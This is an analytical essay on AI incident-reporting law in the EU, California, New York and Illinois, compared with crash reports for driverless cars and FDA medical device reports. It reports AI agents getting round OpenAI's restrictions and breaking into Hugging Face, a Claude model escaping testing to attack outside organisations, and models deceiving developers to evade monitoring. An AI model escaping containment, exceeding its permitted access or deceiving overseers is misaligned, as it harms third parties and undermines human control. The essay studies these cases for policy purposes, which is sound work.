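Nobody knows yet how well these rules work, because the EU postponed most of them in an amendment passed in July 2026, the Digital Omnibus. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the delay covers most of the duties in the AI Act's third chapter. The reporting duty is in the ninth chapter, so a lawyer could argue that it wasn't delayed, but an authority would struggle to enforce it before the rules that define a high-risk system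 apply.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

Separate rules already apply to the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*).

A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives two of them: five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Commission has also published a reporting template. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and providers must keep their records for five years, according to act legal's *Serious incident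 reporting under the EU AI Act*. Keeping records that long would help investigators a good deal if they include logs, which companies may otherwise delete after 30 days.

These rules don't set a seven-day deadline for the AI Office to respond, as they do for national authorities dealing with high-risk systems. The AI Office does have strong powers, but it can choose whether to use them. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

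The Commission can also make a company's own promises binding. If OpenAI formally offered its August plan for handling warnings as a commitment, the Commission could make it a legal duty, provided the plan addressed a risk on the scale the act covers. OpenAI could then no longer quietly drop the rule that staff pause an activity when they can't explain an alert within 30 minutes.

### California, New York and Illinois

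Wei and Heim found that in July 2025 only the EU and China required incident reports about general-purpose AI. California joined them that September with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

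Four kinds of event count:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, results in actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception that a test was designed to provoke doesn't count.

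A report under SB 53 can be very short. It has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The office must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027, and members of the public can send it reports too. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the law doesn't require the office to investigate a report, and the office can't order a company to change or withdraw a model.

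New York's RAISE Act, whose duties begin in January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so an event that falls outside California's definition doesn't have to be reported under the other two laws either.

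SB 53's supporters can reply that the act is mainly meant to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends it on these grounds and treats sorting incident information as a choice California still has to make. The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which could cover some dangers the incident reports leave out. But a law meant to gather evidence should collect reports of strange behaviour before it hurts anyone, and SB 53 does this only through its deception category.

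### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

The first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said California should have kept an earlier, stronger bill that the governor vetoed.

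Arnold and Llerena explain why the case was doubtful. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have been using every available means to solve their task without trying to hide anything. The test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably didn't apply. The hardest condition to meet was a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because a limited break-in is far less serious than 50 deaths.

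They also point out that a company often can't tell whether a model was deceptive until it has investigated. A law that requires a report only when deception is established therefore misses the cases where a report would be most useful. They would rather base the duty to report on whether an event was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in a dangerous field or exposed a security failure. The breach meets all three conditions. This seems a better test, particularly for a report that takes an hour to write.

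In Europe, the argument was about the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. MLex (2026) reports that the exemption does not cover real-world testing, but that it is unclear how the act applies when a model escapes from a supposedly sealed test. The main model in the breach was unreleased, but European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues that the other one, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale in Europe and so was subject to a reporting duty.

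OpenAI did notify the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Their concern is justified, because if the unreleased model had acted alone, the break-in would have done the same damage to Hugging Face, but the argument based on Sol would not have applied. Companies tend to run their most capable models internally before releasing them, so this gap covers some of the models regulators most need to hear about.

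OpenAI sent the Commission a report about the wiki incident, but a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when. The agents had used the wiki in the spring. The Next Web points out that nobody had shown any measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines obviously applied. Those deadlines also start only once somebody becomes aware of an incident, and outside researchers revealed this one.

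Regnier said that reports are not "just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company intends to take. This is encouraging because it suggests the AI Office reads reports to learn how a company plans to fix the problem, as well as what happened.

### What the AI Office did next

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and first used them that month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission demanded information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright.

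Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, revealed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the breaches. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting, the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. OpenAI's long technical report had been public since August, so even an unusually detailed voluntary account evidently left out information the regulator wanted.

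Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, says that by November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about changed practices is the most useful one here because outsiders can't see most of the repairs OpenAI promised, but the Commission can demand evidence of them and fine the company if its answers are incomplete.

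On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds the Commission's more cautious statement that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter said the incidents might count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, an approach that could get round the exemption for testing. Legal experts had already questioned whether the act reaches that far.

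If the Commission goes ahead, its formal investigation will start about five months after the Hugging Face breach. In that time, another OpenAI model escaped and the company rewrote its rules for stopping a run. A regulator this slow can't contain an incident, but it can still check whether the new rules work and stop a company from abandoning them once public attention fades. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare. Without that capacity, the AI Office would have to rely on the companies' own documents.

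On 18 November California published recommendations that would give the state stronger powers, but they are not yet law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them. They would expand incident reporting, require independent testing during training as well as before release, and make companies prepare verified ways to shut down their models. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

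The shutdown power would fill the biggest gap in SB 53, but it suits only emergencies. Most of the faults that companies have fixed after complaints, such as a model flattering people, call for a smaller change. A state that can only impose a fine or a shutdown will probably use neither for these faults.

### From a crash report to a recall

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Its order is much easier to apply than the AI laws because a company checks whether a crash met listed conditions, such as an injured pedestrian or an inflated air bag, without first having to work out whether the software was to blame.

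On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began pulling the taxi over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

At the time, companies had one day to report a serious crash. Cruise filed its report the next day but left out the dragging, which revealed the software fault. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise later hired to investigate, found that Cruise's staff had meant to show officials a video of the crash without explaining it, and that a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it properly.

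NHTSA opened an investigation that month into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The department said it had learned about the dragging from another government agency, not from Cruise.

In early November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. The corrected version would keep a car stationary after a crash like this one. Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might occur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. NHTSA has the power to order a recall but did not have to use it. Companies usually recall a product themselves when they know a regulator can make them.

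This was a strong fix by the standard of the action hierarchy. The recall notice was also public and specific, so other makers of driverless cars could test whether theirs would make the same mistake. Companies won't be able to do that with California's public summaries of AI incidents, which will be anonymised and aggregated. But the state's suspension probably protected more people in the short term than the recall did, because Cruise had already taken its driverless cars off the road before the recall.

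The false report caused Cruise more trouble than an honest one would have. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to report in more detail for at least two years. It also paid $500,000 to settle a criminal case over the omission. NHTSA has since extended its deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. The extra time might produce fuller reports, though lack of time was not why Cruise's staff left out the dragging.

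### Reports on AI medical devices

Medical device makers must report deaths and serious injuries to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), along with malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. The rule on malfunctions covers many near misses, which the EU and state AI laws mostly leave out. Hospitals must also report some incidents, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

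Many of the reports contain too little information to be useful. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have played a part in 108 of them (25%), and that another 148 (34%) lacked enough information to tell. They concluded that the FDA's system would not be enough to track harm from AI in medicine.

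Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) came to a similar view in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. Of the roughly 950 devices it covers, a few accounted for nearly all of the reports. Babic and colleagues also argue that the forms are better suited to devices that break than to software that becomes less accurate as a hospital's patients change. A nurse can easily see that a pump has cracked, but not that a program misses slightly more tumours than it did last year, because each miss looks like an ordinary error.

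The reports can still reveal problems that nobody would find by testing the software alone. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 reported events. Most of the problems involved the data going into the device, such as a poor-quality scan, rather than the algorithm's output. Only 7% involved how people used the device, but those were about four times as likely to harm a patient.

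*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) covers 950 devices, 60 of which had been recalled a total of 182 times, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA clearance. Lee and colleagues connect this to weak testing before clearance, because many of these devices reached hospitals without being tested on patients.

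That is an average of three recalls for each recalled device, which could mean that early repairs failed or that users kept finding new faults. A study of recall totals can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't show how many recalls began with a hospital's report and how many with the manufacturer's own checks. The FDA's power to require a recall clearly gets products corrected, but there is much less evidence that the FDA decides when to act based on incident reports.

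### Does compulsion help?

People who favour mandatory reports can cite Cruise as evidence. Although the company wanted to say as little as possible, it publicly admitted the fault and corrected it within five weeks of the crash. A voluntary scheme would have had little influence over such a company. But the report alone was not enough. Officials also needed the video and the power to suspend permits or order a recall, and one agency had to tell another what it knew.

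Critics expect legal duties to produce defensive paperwork, and the Cruise case also supports them, since the company's lawyers and officials met the deadline with a report that left out the main fact. AI companies have similar reasons to be careful. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns that failing to report under the EU rules for high-risk systems can lead to fines, restrictions and withdrawal, and that companies may also face civil claims from users. The European Commission wants the reports to detect risks early and also to ensure accountability, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and these aims can conflict. A company's lawyer who reads about accountability will probably advise engineers to describe the incident without speculating about its cause.

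Arnold and Llerena identify a worse danger than dull reports, which is that a reporting law can discourage companies from looking for problems. If a company has to report whatever its risk assessments find, but the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, it can avoid bad news by testing less. A badly designed law could also make a company regret having started monitoring.

Voluntary schemes such as NASA's can get much fuller accounts. OpenAI's voluntary report on the Hugging Face breach contained far more than the date and short description that SB 53 would have required, but OpenAI left the wiki incident out of the report. Arnold and Llerena observe that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than a rival that keeps quiet. This gives the most open companies a reason to disclose less.

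It would be difficult to give AI developers the confidentiality that NASA gives pilots who report problems. There are thousands of airline pilots, and an alert about a confusing runway sign seldom reveals which pilot reported it. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a report detailed enough to be useful would often identify the company. Confidentiality could protect individual engineers better if they could report to a neutral body outside their company. California's emergency office already has to accept reports from the public, but it can't promise an engineer that the company won't guess who wrote one.

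The most workable approach is probably to require a short notice for a wide range of events, including near misses, and a fuller report only when the regulator asks for one. Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar for cases where a long report would interfere with containing an incident. They would also let companies report less urgent events periodically, and combine and anonymise some of them. A notice with only the words "agents in a hacking test scanned our own network on 27 June, and the test is continuing" would have taken minutes to write, and would have given somebody outside OpenAI a chance to ask why the test was continuing, about two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.
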